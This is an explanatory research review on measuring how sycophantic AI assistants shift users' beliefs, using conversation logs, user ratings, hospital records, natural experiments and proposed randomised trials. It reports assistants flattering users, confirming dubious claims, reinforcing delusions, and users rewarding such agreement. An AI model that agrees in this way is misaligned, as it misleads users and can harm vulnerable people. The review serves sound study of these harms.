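The researchers checked the classifier for actualised distortion less thoroughly. They adjusted its instructions until it agreed with them on a handful of real examples, and they argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have flagged many more conversations. That is a fair argument that false alarms are rare among all conversations, but they could still make up most of the flags, since a false alarm rate of 0.03 per cent would account for most of the 0.048 per cent of conversations flagged.

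Other errors lower the count, because the screening step discards some conversations that should be included. When the researchers ran the full classifier on 5,000 unscreened conversations, they found that screening would have removed about 12 per cent of those with moderate or severe potential.

For a more direct check, people could read a random sample of the flagged conversations. A sample of 200 would estimate the share of correct flags with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Privacy is the obstacle, but a person did read some conversations that users had submitted with a rating, so checking the flags in that group looks feasible.

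### What a log leaves out

Suppose Marta tells Claude that a supplement cured her cough, Claude says she is clearly right, and she replies, "This makes so much sense." The log records the agreement and her enthusiasm, but not whether she was already almost certain before Claude replied, whether she was just being polite, or what she believes a week later, after a pharmacist has dismissed the idea.

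The log also can't show what she would have believed without the conversation. She might have gone to the enthusiasts' forum instead and become even more certain. Even a perfect classifier couldn't determine this, because the transcript doesn't contain the necessary information.

Logs also miss outcomes that people never report. Someone who ends a friendship on Claude's advice and regrets it has no particular reason to tell Claude. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actualised distortion are probably too low. But false alarms make the figures too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

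Often a reader can't tell from the transcript whether the belief was false. Claude can compare a claim about vaccines with the scientific consensus. But one example in its instructions concerns a user who suspects her husband of poisoning her, and no one could know from the chat whether he is. In such cases, a flag means that the assistant was more certain than the evidence allowed, which is useful to know about the assistant but doesn't show that the user was wrong.

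The share of conversations rated severe doesn't show what share of users are affected. If 50,000 people had 20 conversations each, and 760 of those million conversations were rated severe, the 760 could come from 760 different people (1.5 per cent of users) or from 38 people whose every conversation was severe (0.076 per cent). The first would suggest a common problem that passes quickly, while the second would look more like a few people in a spiral. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so their results fit either case.

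### Do people like these conversations?

To look further back, Sharma and colleagues used conversations that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. They sampled more than 500,000 from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Signs of actualised distortion also rose in the summer, then fell towards the end of the period.

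The rise roughly followed the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the rate rose over months, whereas a change in the model alone would have produced a sudden jump. People had more conversations on high-risk topics as the year went on, but this doesn't explain the whole rise, since the rate also rose within those topics.

The people giving ratings may have changed too. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 400 are complaints about failed tasks. If a better model then prevents 300 of the failures, the risky share rises from 5 to 7 per cent without a single extra risky conversation. (These numbers are invented as well.)

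People who rate conversations are not typical users. About 22 per cent of rated conversations passed the study's first screening step, compared with 7 per cent of ordinary ones.

The ratings may be the study's most important result. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher proportion of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. This held for each of the three problems and across topics. Conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief were also rated above average. Those in which the user had acted on Claude's advice against their own values were rated much lower, often because the user had come back to express regret.

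This makes sense because people can see when a message Claude wrote for them has been badly received, but someone who has just acquired a false belief thinks they have learned something. A developer who relied on user approval would therefore notice the first kind of failure but reward the second. Much of the evidence that people reward agreement came from paid annotators or simulated users, whereas these ratings came from real users judging their own conversations.

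The link between risky conversations and higher approval is still only a correlation. People rated whole conversations, and we don't know how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. Part of the link may also come from how the researchers defined distortion. Someone unhappy with an answer is more likely to argue with it and to press thumbs-down, and arguing lowers the severity rating. This would make risky conversations look popular even if nobody cared about being agreed with.

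The researchers also tested whether a reward model would pass this preference on to an assistant. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a bad response, such as a request to confirm a dubious claim, and generated 32 responses to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the best response from batches of different sizes. Picking from larger batches made little difference to the share of bad responses, so this reward model neither amplified users' apparent preference for them nor corrected the problem.

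### Counting users in distress

OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.01 per cent of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users may be unusually attached to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07 per cent is about 560,000 people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

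OpenAI acknowledges the false alarm problem in a footnote. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company accepts some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but doesn't say how many of its flags are correct.

There doesn't seem to be a newer rate. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) raised the number of weekly users to over 900 million but gave no new estimate of how many were in distress. More recent figures concern the assistant's behaviour. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI says its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99 per cent of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86 per cent for an earlier model. That would be a welcome improvement if it holds up in real use, but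 it wouldn't show whether fewer users are in distress.

The 0.07 per cent is also hard to interpret without a population baseline, the rate we would expect if ChatGPT had no effect. Suppose that 0.21 per cent of adults show signs of psychosis or mania in any given week, and that a third of them show those signs in what they type. Then 0.07 per cent of users would show signs even if ChatGPT had never made anyone worse. If the expected rate were 0.03 per cent, the other 0.04 percentage points could come from harm done by ChatGPT, from false alarms, or from unwell people using it more than others do. Mills Rodrigo (2026) notes in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* that it is difficult to establish a causal link between distress and turning to a chatbot. A fall in the rate would be just as ambiguous, because people in distress might have stopped using ChatGPT.

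Medical records supply some of what chat logs lack, because a clinician has met the patient and may know their history. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a study of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. Researchers searched the records for terms related to AI, narrowed the results to patients with a diagnosis of psychosis, and read the remaining records. *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports that they judged chatbot use to have worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 patients, or 0.013 per cent. In 18 of these patients the chatbot had amplified ideas they already held, and in just three it had set off symptoms in someone who had none before.

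A Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in a similar way. Gazeta.ru's *Назван способ самолечения, ухудшающий симптомы психических расстройств* (2026) reports that they found 126 whose notes reflected chatbot use. The team saw possible harm in 38 of these patients, most often stronger delusions (11 patients). Another 32 had used chatbots for information about their condition or for informal support.

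These rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's. The hospital studies count, over several years, patients whom researchers thought a chatbot had harmed, while OpenAI counts anyone with possible signs of illness in one week, whatever the cause. The hospital rates may be too low, as Lee points out, because chatbot use won't appear in the notes if nobody asks about it. The researchers also had no control group, so they had to judge how each patient would have fared without a chatbot.

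Clinicians' impressions differ. The Vanderbilt team began its study after seeing more patients with delusions related to AI. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston who specialises in psychosis, says that news reports led him to expect a wave of such patients, but that it never came.

### What logs are good for

Logs can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Few researchers would have guessed that distortion more often involves an assistant's confident claims about other people's thoughts than its claims about the outside world. An experiment on that subject would now be more relevant to ordinary use than another one on gun control. Logs from people already known to have had delusions can also show researchers what to look for, though they can't show how often such problems occur, because they were chosen from cases where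 something had gone wrong. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports that chatbots frequently reinforced such users' beliefs.

Developers can also use logs to compare versions of an assistant, even with an imperfect classifier. In the invented example, the classifier flagged about 1,450 conversations in a million, of which 450 were real cases. If a new version halved the number of real cases from 500 to 250, the flags would fall to about 1,225. That drop of 225 is close to the true drop of 250, but flags would fall by only 16 per cent, while real cases would fall by 50 per cent. This comparison works only if the classifier and the users stay the same. OpenAI warns that its measurements may not be comparable over time because its tools change. A developer can partly solve this by running the new classifier on old conversations,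 if it has kept them.

Logs can also help researchers decide whom to survey. If the true rate were 0.05 per cent, researchers would have to read about 200,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 100 real cases. They would need to read only about 320 conversations flagged by the hypothetical classifier, even though most of its flags are wrong. They could then ask the users in those flagged conversations, and similar users whose conversations weren't flagged, what they believe now and how sure they are.

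## Why is there no control group, and can natural experiments replace one?

Surveying the users in flagged conversations would show what they believe now, but not what they would have believed without the assistant. Estimating that requires a control group, but the way companies release assistants leaves hardly anyone to form one. A natural experiment can sometimes supply the comparison. This is an event outside researchers' control that exposes some people and not others almost arbitrarily. Researchers have tried this approach with ChatGPT's release, a companion app and a petition-writing tool. They found changes in what people wrote online but didn't measure anyone's beliefs, and only the petition study's comparison looks reliable.

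### Two missing groups

Two control groups are missing. People who never use assistants would show how assistants have affected beliefs overall. People who use a version of the same assistant optimised less for user approval would show what that optimisation adds.

The first group is now hard to find, but a developer can create the second at any time by leaving a random share of users on a different version (a holdout).

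### What stands in the way

The first obstacle to a control group is how quickly AI assistants and their updates reach users. Television reached some towns years before others, so researchers could compare towns with and without it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the web on 30 November 2022, and people in most of the world could try it that day. The GPT‑4o update reached all its users within two days.

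Non-users also differ from users. Marta's aunt, for example, distrusts computers and has had the same doctor for thirty years. This problem gets worse as assistants spread. When 5 people in 100 use one, the other 95 include many who are much like the users, but by the time 90 do, the remaining 10 have held out for years and are less likely to resemble the users.

People who give up one assistant can also switch to another. If half of a control group moves from ChatGPT to an equally agreeable Gemini, a true effect of 6 points will look like 3.

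The assistant may also change during a study. Someone who used Claude from December 2025 to May 2026 could have started with Opus 4.5 and finished with Opus 4.7. An effect averaged over those months cannot be attributed to any one model, and the developer may have replaced all the models involved by the time the researchers publish.

Then there is spillover, the influence of treated people on untreated ones. Marta tells her brother what the assistant said about her cough. He has never used an assistant, but he also reads online comments that other people's assistants drafted. Suppose assistants make users 10 points surer of a false claim, and users pass on enough of this to make non-users 4 points surer. A comparison of the two groups finds a gap of 6 points. It understates the effect on users and misses the effect on non-users completely. If 80 per cent of people use assistants, average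 confidence across the whole population has risen by 8.8 points. (Spillover can also exaggerate an effect, if non-users react against what they hear.)

Finally, there is little earlier data to compare today's beliefs with. Long-running surveys asked about politics and vaccines before 2022, but not about the private matters people now take to assistants, such as whether a supplement worked or who started a quarrel. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, describe a similar gap in AI projects for charities and governments, where researchers often treat deployment as the end of the project and may not rigorously check whether the system helped.

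### Comparing changes instead of levels

When two groups differ from the start, researchers can compare how much each one changes. This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a developer gives a more agreeable version of its assistant to Irish users in March and to New Zealanders in June. Researchers ask users in both countries, in February and again in May, how sure they are that a certain supplement prevents colds. (The numbers are invented.)

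| | February | May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland (new version from March) | 52% | 60% | +8 |
| New Zealand (old version until June) | 45% | 50% | +5 |
| Ireland minus New Zealand | +7 | +10 | **+3** |

Between February and May, confidence rose by 8 points among the Irish and by 5 points among the New Zealanders, who did not get the update. Subtracting the second rise from the first gives an estimated effect of 3 points. Comparing the two groups only in May would give 10 points, but the Irish were already 7 points more confident before the update.

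This estimate is correct only if Irish confidence would also have risen by 5 points without the update. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption, and it looks doubtful here because Ireland is coming out of winter between February and May while New Zealand is entering it. If the end of winter would have lowered Irish confidence by 2 points, the true effect of the update was 10 points, not 3.

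Researchers can use earlier years to check whether the two countries usually follow similar trends, and here they would soon notice seasonal differences. They can't run the same check for the months after the update, because nobody can observe what would have happened in Ireland in May without it.

### ChatGPT's release and political comments

ChatGPT became available to everyone on Reddit at once, so *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) uses the previous year as its control. It takes comments from r/politics, the site's largest political forum, in the three months before and the three months after the release, and compares the change between the two periods with the change over the same months a year earlier. The data cover 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors.

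They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by matching its phrases to those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021. "Gun violence" counts as liberal, for instance, and "illegal immigrants" as conservative. They then sorted the commenters into liberal-leaning, neutral and conservative-leaning groups by their average scores between 1 June and 1 December 2021.

After ChatGPT's release, comments by liberal-leaning authors moved 0.003 further in the liberal direction than the previous year's pattern would predict, and comments by conservative-leaning authors moved about as far in the conservative direction. Because most comments score close to zero, Wang and colleagues calculate that a shift of this size would put a median comment among the most extreme 30 per cent on its side. Comments also became slightly less hostile and toxic.

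The political shift was much larger among the less active authors. Their comments also became longer and easier for a language model to predict, as machine-written text tends to be. Replies that a detector flagged as machine-written moved towards the position of the text they answered. The researchers see this as a sign of sycophancy.

Even if all of this is right, it concerns comments, not beliefs. Suppose Marta's brother, a mild conservative, pastes someone's post into ChatGPT and asks for a reply. ChatGPT echoes the post, and he publishes the result without much thought. The forum now contains a more conservative comment, but his views haven't changed. Wang and colleagues say that they found a change in what people post, and that text alone can't show a change in belief.

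The detector is also a weak point. It gave the average comment only a 28.6 per cent chance of being human, although three of the four three-month periods came before ChatGPT existed. Wang and colleagues counted the 30 per cent of comments with the lowest scores as machine-assisted, so people must have written many of those unaided. Random errors average out over millions of comments, as they argue, but errors will not average out if the detector consistently misclassifies a particular human style as machine-written.

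The way the study sorted its authors may be a more serious problem. The sorting period ran until 1 December 2021, so it includes the whole "before" period of the comparison year. Some people will have ended up in the liberal group partly by chance, perhaps because they spent that autumn arguing about gun violence. On average, such people score closer to the middle afterwards, which is called regression to the mean.

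This could create polarisation where there was none. Suppose the liberal group averages −0.013 in autumn 2021, when the sorting takes place, and −0.010 the following winter. A year later, it averages −0.010 both before and after ChatGPT's release. Nothing happened when ChatGPT arrived, but the method gives

(−0.010 − −0.010) − (−0.010 − −0.013) = −0.003,

an apparent shift in the liberal direction of the same size as the one in the study. The conservative group would show the mirror image.

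Regression to the mean would also explain several other results. The shift appeared immediately after the release, when few people can have been using ChatGPT for political arguments. It was largest among people who comment least, whose averages depend most on chance. When the researchers pretended the release had come six months earlier, the less active commenters shifted the opposite way. We would expect this if, in the comparison year, the sorting period fell after the pretend date instead of before it. None of this proves that the finding is an artefact. A good test would be to sort the commenters only by their comments from June to August 2021, which the researchers also collected.

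Wang and colleagues tested other explanations by moving the release date back by three weeks, six months and a year, and found no polarisation at any of these dates. The three-week test is useful because its date is close to the American midterm elections of 8 November 2022. But tests of earlier dates can't rule out the influence of later events, such as a congressional committee's referral of Donald Trump for prosecution on 19 December.

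The elections could also explain the fall in hostility. There was an election campaign in the months before ChatGPT's release but not in the same months of 2021, so tempers may have cooled after the vote. Comments that the detector classed as human also became more civil, and Wang and colleagues suggest that polite machine-written comments changed the tone of the whole forum. If so, this spillover means that even people who wrote every word themselves could not have served as a control group. But post-election calm, or machine-written text that the detector missed, would produce much the same rise in civility.

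### Replika users and three control groups

Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner, has far fewer users than ChatGPT, so there are still plenty of non-users to compare its users with. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, found 3,451 Reddit users who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in the app's main forum. They collected everything these people had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum.

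The researchers used three control groups: people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people from forums about films and cute animals who hadn't posted about AI assistants. They then used propensity score matching, which meant estimating how likely each person was to be a Replika user from their earlier posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress, and comparing people with similar likelihoods. Matching left 1,984 Replika users, 5,657 people in the voice assistant group, and between 5,849 and 6,770 in each of the other two groups.

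Classifiers trained on forums about loneliness, depression and suicide marked posts that used similar language. The table gives the difference-in-differences estimates, in per cent. A positive number means such language rose among Replika users relative to the control group.

| Language resembling | Compared with chatbot users | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with people not posting about AI |
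|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

All nine estimates are statistically significant, and it is reassuring that they point in the same direction with such different control groups. But the groups share a weakness, because people often turn to a companion app when something has gone wrong. One man Yuan and colleagues interviewed had lost his girlfriend, and chatted with a celebrity character that reminded him of her. If someone's partner dies in March and they install Replika in April, they will write more about loneliness in the following year whatever the app does. Matching on the previous year's posts won't solve this, because most of those posts date from before the death.

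Replika users also gain a new place to write about loneliness. The study used their whole Reddit histories, which after the starting date include posts in Replika forums, where people often explain that they were lonely. Users could therefore mention loneliness more often without having become lonelier.

The relative rise in loneliness among Replika users may reflect a fall in the control groups. The paper's before-and-after figures seem to show that language expressing loneliness hardly changed among Replika users (+0.03) but fell in all three control groups (by 0.30 to 0.47). Regression to the mean could have contributed here too. Matching selects film fans whose earlier posts looked as troubled as those of Replika users. Some of them were probably having an unusually bad year and would have sounded more cheerful the next year anyway.

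Yuan and colleagues accept that their study can't establish causation. It also provides little evidence about the effects of optimising for approval, because Replika differs from ChatGPT in far more than how readily it agrees. And a classifier that detects lonely language doesn't show whether people have come to believe their friends don't care about them, the kind of belief an agreeable companion might encourage.

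### The writing tool that reached Australia late

A staggered launch gives researchers a better comparison because the company, not the users, decides who gets the product first. The petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada got access on 2 October 2023, and Australians got it on 15 December. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used those eleven weeks as a natural experiment.

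The petition study compared access to the writing tool with no access, without trying to identify who had used it. This avoids both the unreliable detection in the r/politics study and a comparison between people who like such tools and people who don't. A separate estimate suggested that the tool had written more than half of the petitions in the countries that had it.

Access lengthened the median petition by 54 words, from about 110, and made its vocabulary more varied and harder to read. It also made petitions more alike, raising their average similarity by 23 per cent. But they did no better with readers. The share that got at least one comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, though the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3, so there may have been no change.

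The evidence for parallel trends is fairly good. Petitions in Australia and the other three countries followed similar trends for 65 weeks before the company began testing the tool. The number of people writing petitions did not follow parallel trends, so the researchers didn't use the method for that outcome.

The main weakness is that Australia was the only control country in the main analysis, so anything that happened only in Australia in those weeks could be mistaken for an effect of the tool. For example, Australians voted in a national referendum on 14 October, which may have led to unusual petitions. However, a second analysis that added New Zealand and India gave similar results, and a referendum in Australia is unlikely to explain a 49 per cent increase in length elsewhere.

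The study compares having a built-in tool with not having one. It does not compare AI with no AI, because people in all four countries could already paste in a draft from ChatGPT. This is the right comparison for a website deciding whether to add a built-in tool. It is more like comparing two versions of an assistant than comparing an assistant with no assistant.

Its results also show the risk of inferring beliefs from text. Independent raters found petitions from the period with AI access much more persuasive than earlier ones (d = 0.86), but the petitions did not gain more support from readers. A researcher who had only the ratings would probably have predicted an increase. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts may have lacked personal detail, that readers may have suspected AI, or that people may have done less to promote petitions they hadn't really written.

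Before the full launch, Change.org tested the tool on some of its users for 26 weeks. That test could have been a better experiment than the staggered launch, but the researchers had to exclude those weeks because they couldn't see who had access. The company was also trying different instructions for the tool during the test, which made the style of petitions fluctuate. Change.org presumably knew which users had which version.

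### Outages, bans and withdrawn models

Other events cut people off from an assistant, or change the assistant, for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. How much researchers can learn from such an event depends on how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether anyone was already measuring beliefs.

Outages are the most arbitrary of these events. A failure at three in the afternoon in London interrupts the working day there, while most of Australia is asleep. But an outage prevents very few conversations. If it stops one user in 100 from having a chat that would have moved a belief by 4 points, the average changes by 0.04 points. If the standard deviation is 15 points, researchers would need about 2.2 million people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that change.

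We could learn more from an outage about where people go instead. If visits to supplement forums jump while ChatGPT is down, and visits to pharmacy websites don't, that is useful evidence about which source the assistant has replaced. The evidence would be incomplete, since many people will open another assistant or wait.

Bans last longer. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023, after an order from the country's data protection authority, and restored it about four weeks later. Researchers could compare how beliefs changed over those weeks in Italy and in a country such as Spain. But ChatGPT was only four months old. If 5 per cent of Italians were using it regularly, and losing it changed one of their beliefs by 4 points, the national average would move by 0.2 points, and a survey would need about 88,000 people in each country to detect the change. If half the population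 were using it, about 900 would be enough.

These sample sizes apply only if nothing else changed beliefs in one country but not the other. But news of a ban may itself make people trust assistants less. Anyone with a VPN (software that makes a computer appear to be in another country) can also get round the ban. And a ban on one assistant in 2026 would mostly push people towards its competitors. Comparing the two countries would then measure the effect of losing ChatGPT while Gemini is still available, rather than the effect of having no assistant.

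Model updates come closest to isolating the effect of optimising for approval, since people keep using the same assistant while its manner changes. In April 2025, a GPT‑4o update gave users a more sycophantic assistant for about four days, without their asking for it. Estimating its effect on beliefs with difference-in-differences would require the average beliefs of people who got the update and people who didn't, both before and after it. All four averages are missing because there are no belief surveys from before or after those four days.

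The missing control group is the easier problem to fix. Every ChatGPT user on the affected model was exposed, but people who used only Claude or Gemini that week could have served as a comparison group, provided that their beliefs normally changed in parallel with those of ChatGPT users. The missing surveys can't be replaced, because asking people now how sure they were about something on 23 April 2025 would mostly test their memory, and what they have heard since would affect their answers. OpenAI may still have the conversations, which could show whether users wrote more confidently during those days, but that would again be evidence about what people wrote rather than what they believed.

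Researchers can also study what happens when users lose a model or feature instead of gaining one. Replika's developer once abruptly removed erotic roleplay from the app, and Yuan and colleagues cite research on the distress this caused. Researchers could test whether people become less sure of their views after losing an agreeable assistant. However, upset users may leave for another app, and those who stay are then a different group from the original users. A developer can help by announcing the withdrawal a few weeks ahead, which gives researchers time to survey people first.

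Most updates come without that much warning, so the surveys have to be running already. Suppose researchers recruit 5,000 people, record which assistants they use, and ask them the same questions about their beliefs on a random day each month. About 170 people would answer each day, so roughly 670 would answer during a four-day update. Comparing them with the 670 who answered just before the update would probably detect an average shift of about 2.3 points, if the standard deviation is 15. Each person's earlier answers would also show which way they leaned, so the researchers could tell whether the assistant had pushed people further apart even if the average hadn't moved.

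## How could a randomised study of a deployed assistant be run?

Standing surveys might detect the next sycophantic update, but researchers can run a randomised study without waiting for one. Four designs would work with assistants that people already use. A developer could vary how readily its assistant agrees, and outside researchers could encourage people to change the assistant's settings, pay them to stop using it, or alter its answers in their browsers. Similar experiments on social media have shifted political attitudes by about 0.1 standard deviations. Nobody seems to have used any of these designs to measure how an agreeable assistant affects its ordinary users' beliefs.

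### How many people does it take?

Chance differences between the groups can hide a real effect. Researchers therefore usually aim for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is as large as they expect.

With n people in each group, chance typically produces a gap of √(2/n) standard deviations between the two averages. Statisticians call this the standard error. A gap usually counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, and to clear that bar four times out of five, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

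n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d² people per group.

Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations therefore requires 392 people in each group, and detecting an effect of 0.05 requires about 6,300. An average effect of 0.05 could still matter. If one user in ten discusses a certain belief with the assistant, and the conversations move those people by half a standard deviation, the average across all users moves by 0.05.

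A study needs fewer participants if it asks the same people before and after. If their two answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answer cuts the sample needed to detect an effect of 0.05 from about 6,300 people per group to about 2,300, or 36 per cent (1 − 0.8²). If a fifth of participants drop out, researchers have to start with about 7,900 people per group to finish with 6,300.

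### A holdout run by the developer

To compare an approving assistant with a more neutral one, a developer needs two versions of the same assistant that differ only in how readily they agree. The developer could train one version with less weight on user approval, or add a line to its system prompt, as OpenAI did after its GPT‑4o update.

The developer asks a random sample of users what they believe and how sure they are, then randomly assigns half of them to the less agreeable version. Perhaps three months later, it repeats the questions. It analyses everyone in their assigned group, even those who have stopped using the assistant, because otherwise the study would compare people who liked one version with people who liked the other. An agreeable assistant pushes people in different directions, so the main outcome should be how far each person has moved in the direction they initially leaned.

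A company with more than a billion users could easily find enough participants. If only one user in 50 answered both surveys, the developer would have to invite about 630,000 people, roughly one in 1,900 of ChatGPT's weekly users, to detect an effect of 0.05.

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment of this kind that The Washington Post ran on its own website. Over 38 days in the autumn of 2024, 37,561 readers searched the newspaper's archive. Ordinary search results alone were shown to 26,639 of them, while the other 10,922 also saw an AI-written answer above the results. Among readers shown AI answers, 55 per cent came across at least one of the most widely read topics, compared with 37 per cent of the other readers.

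The AI answers account for that whole difference. If we count only the articles people opened, the share was 35 per cent in the AI group. But Lee and colleagues counted an answer as consumed once it appeared on the screen, so the experiment doesn't show that people read the answers or believed them. The newspaper also assigned readers by browser cookie, so someone who searched on both a phone and a laptop could have been in both groups. A developer can avoid this by assigning accounts rather than cookies.

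When the holdout begins may matter as much as its size. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The algorithmic feed shows posts chosen by X's software, while the chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. In total, 4,965 people completed the study.

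Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithm made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it had no detectable effect, even though this group was about three times as large. A study by academics and Meta during the 2020 US election also found that switching off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

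Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep seeing after the algorithm is turned off. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been different to begin with, in ways the survey didn't measure.

Something similar could happen with assistants. If Marta's assistant has agreed with her for two years, three months of franker answers may not undo the effect, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the agreement had no effect. Starting with people who haven't yet used the more agreeable version would be safer. The developer could give some new accounts the less agreeable version from their first day, or withhold an update from a random group of users whenever it might make the assistant more agreeable.

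A holdout can also fail because the two versions differ in more than how often they agree with users. A model trained to flatter less might also become curt, or cautious about everything. If people dislike it, more of them will leave for a competitor or ignore the second survey. The developer might then want to end the experiment early because it is losing customers.

### Encouragement from outside

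Outside researchers can't choose which model ChatGPT runs, but they can ask people to change how it behaves. Many assistants let users write standing instructions. Researchers could recruit a panel, survey everyone's beliefs, and send a random half a message suggesting the instruction "Tell me where I might be wrong before you agree with me." The other half would get a message suggesting an unrelated instruction, such as one asking for shorter answers. A few months later, they would survey everyone again.

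Some people will ignore the message, and some in the other group will write a similar instruction anyway. People who use the instruction will also differ in other ways from those who don't, so the researchers should compare everyone who got the message with everyone who didn't, and then use that comparison to estimate the effect of the instruction.

In an invented example, 30 per cent of the first group use the instruction, compared with 10 per cent of the second. The message has changed what one person in five does. Average confidence in a set of false claims ends up 0.8 points lower in the first group. If the other four in five were unaffected, the whole difference must come from that one fifth, so the effect on them is

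−0.8 / (0.30 − 0.10) = −4 points.

This is the effect on people who use the instruction because of the message. It excludes people who would never use the instruction, who may be the ones an agreeable assistant affects most. The calculation also assumes that the message discourages nobody from using the instruction and affects beliefs only through the instruction. Dividing by one fifth multiplies any other effect of the message on beliefs by five. For example, if reading about flattery made everyone who gets the message 0.4 points more doubtful, the instruction would account for only half of the 0.8, and its true effect would be −2 points.

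Weak encouragement also increases the number of people the study needs. If the instruction has an effect of 0.05 on those who use it, but the message changes the behaviour of only one person in five, the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.01. The study then needs 25 times as many people, or about 157,000 per group. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), about 70 per cent of the students who were allowed to use AI did so, compared with almost none of those who were forbidden to. With a gap that wide, the study would need about 12,800 people per group.

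People may need more than a recommendation before they do what a study encourages. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and, between August and December 2024, encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded video creators. Some of those encouraged got only recommendations. Others also got a dollar for each creator they followed, or a chance to earn $20 in each of nine quizzes about the creators' videos. The recommendations had a modest effect, while people offered the quizzes watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per creator. The main analysis therefore uses only the quiz groups.

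The quizzes also increased people's overall use of social media by about 10 per cent. Chmel and colleagues had paid a placebo group to follow creators who almost never mention politics. That group became more conservative, perhaps because people were spending more time on platforms where right-leaning content was popular. Compared with the placebo group, those following the progressive-minded creators ended up about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal in their policy views. A study of assistants would need a similar placebo group, because paying people to change a setting may also make them use the assistant more.

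### Paying people to stop

Paid abstention, in which researchers pay some participants to stop using an assistant, compares having the assistant with whatever people use instead. Outside researchers can do this without the developer's help. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did so, but it measured social life rather than beliefs.

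The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. Half gave them up for 14 days, and the rest, the control group, for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which includes those on their phone. The control group gave up assistants for a day to make the two groups' experiences more alike, so that people would be less likely to guess what the researchers hoped to find and the groups would differ less in who dropped out.

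After two weeks without AI, people were 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the control group and reported seeing more people in person. Some described asking relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked an assistant. The researchers had designed the study to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, so 0.10 was hard to distinguish from chance (p = 0.03), but the difference was still there two weeks after people could use AI again.

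Zhao and colleagues argue that researchers will increasingly need studies like this as non-users disappear. To use the design to study beliefs, researchers would ask about matters that come up during the two weeks, such as a new ache or a quarrel, because a break that short is unlikely to undo convictions formed over years. They would also ask where people went for answers, since the result depends on whether they consulted a pharmacist or a forum. The comparison can't separate the effect of an assistant's agreement from its other effects.

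Among those who finished the study, 81 per cent of the 14-day group and 92 per cent of the one-day group complied fully. The extension could not block rival assistants' phone apps, so the researchers relied on what participants told them about using those apps.

Dropout was a bigger problem. The final survey reached 86 per cent of the 14-day group but only 74 per cent of the one-day group, perhaps because the 14-day group stood to earn $80 for abstaining and the one-day group less than $6. Suppose the extra finishers in the 14-day group, about 13.5 per cent of its finishers, all gave answers at the same extreme. If answers follow a bell curve, removing these people would move the group's average by about 0.25 standard deviations, so an estimated effect of 0.05 on belief could reflect a true effect anywhere from −0.20 to +0.30. This is a worst case, and the loneliness result remained when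 the researchers adjusted for the kinds of people who had left. But a study looking for small effects would need to pay both groups enough to keep them.

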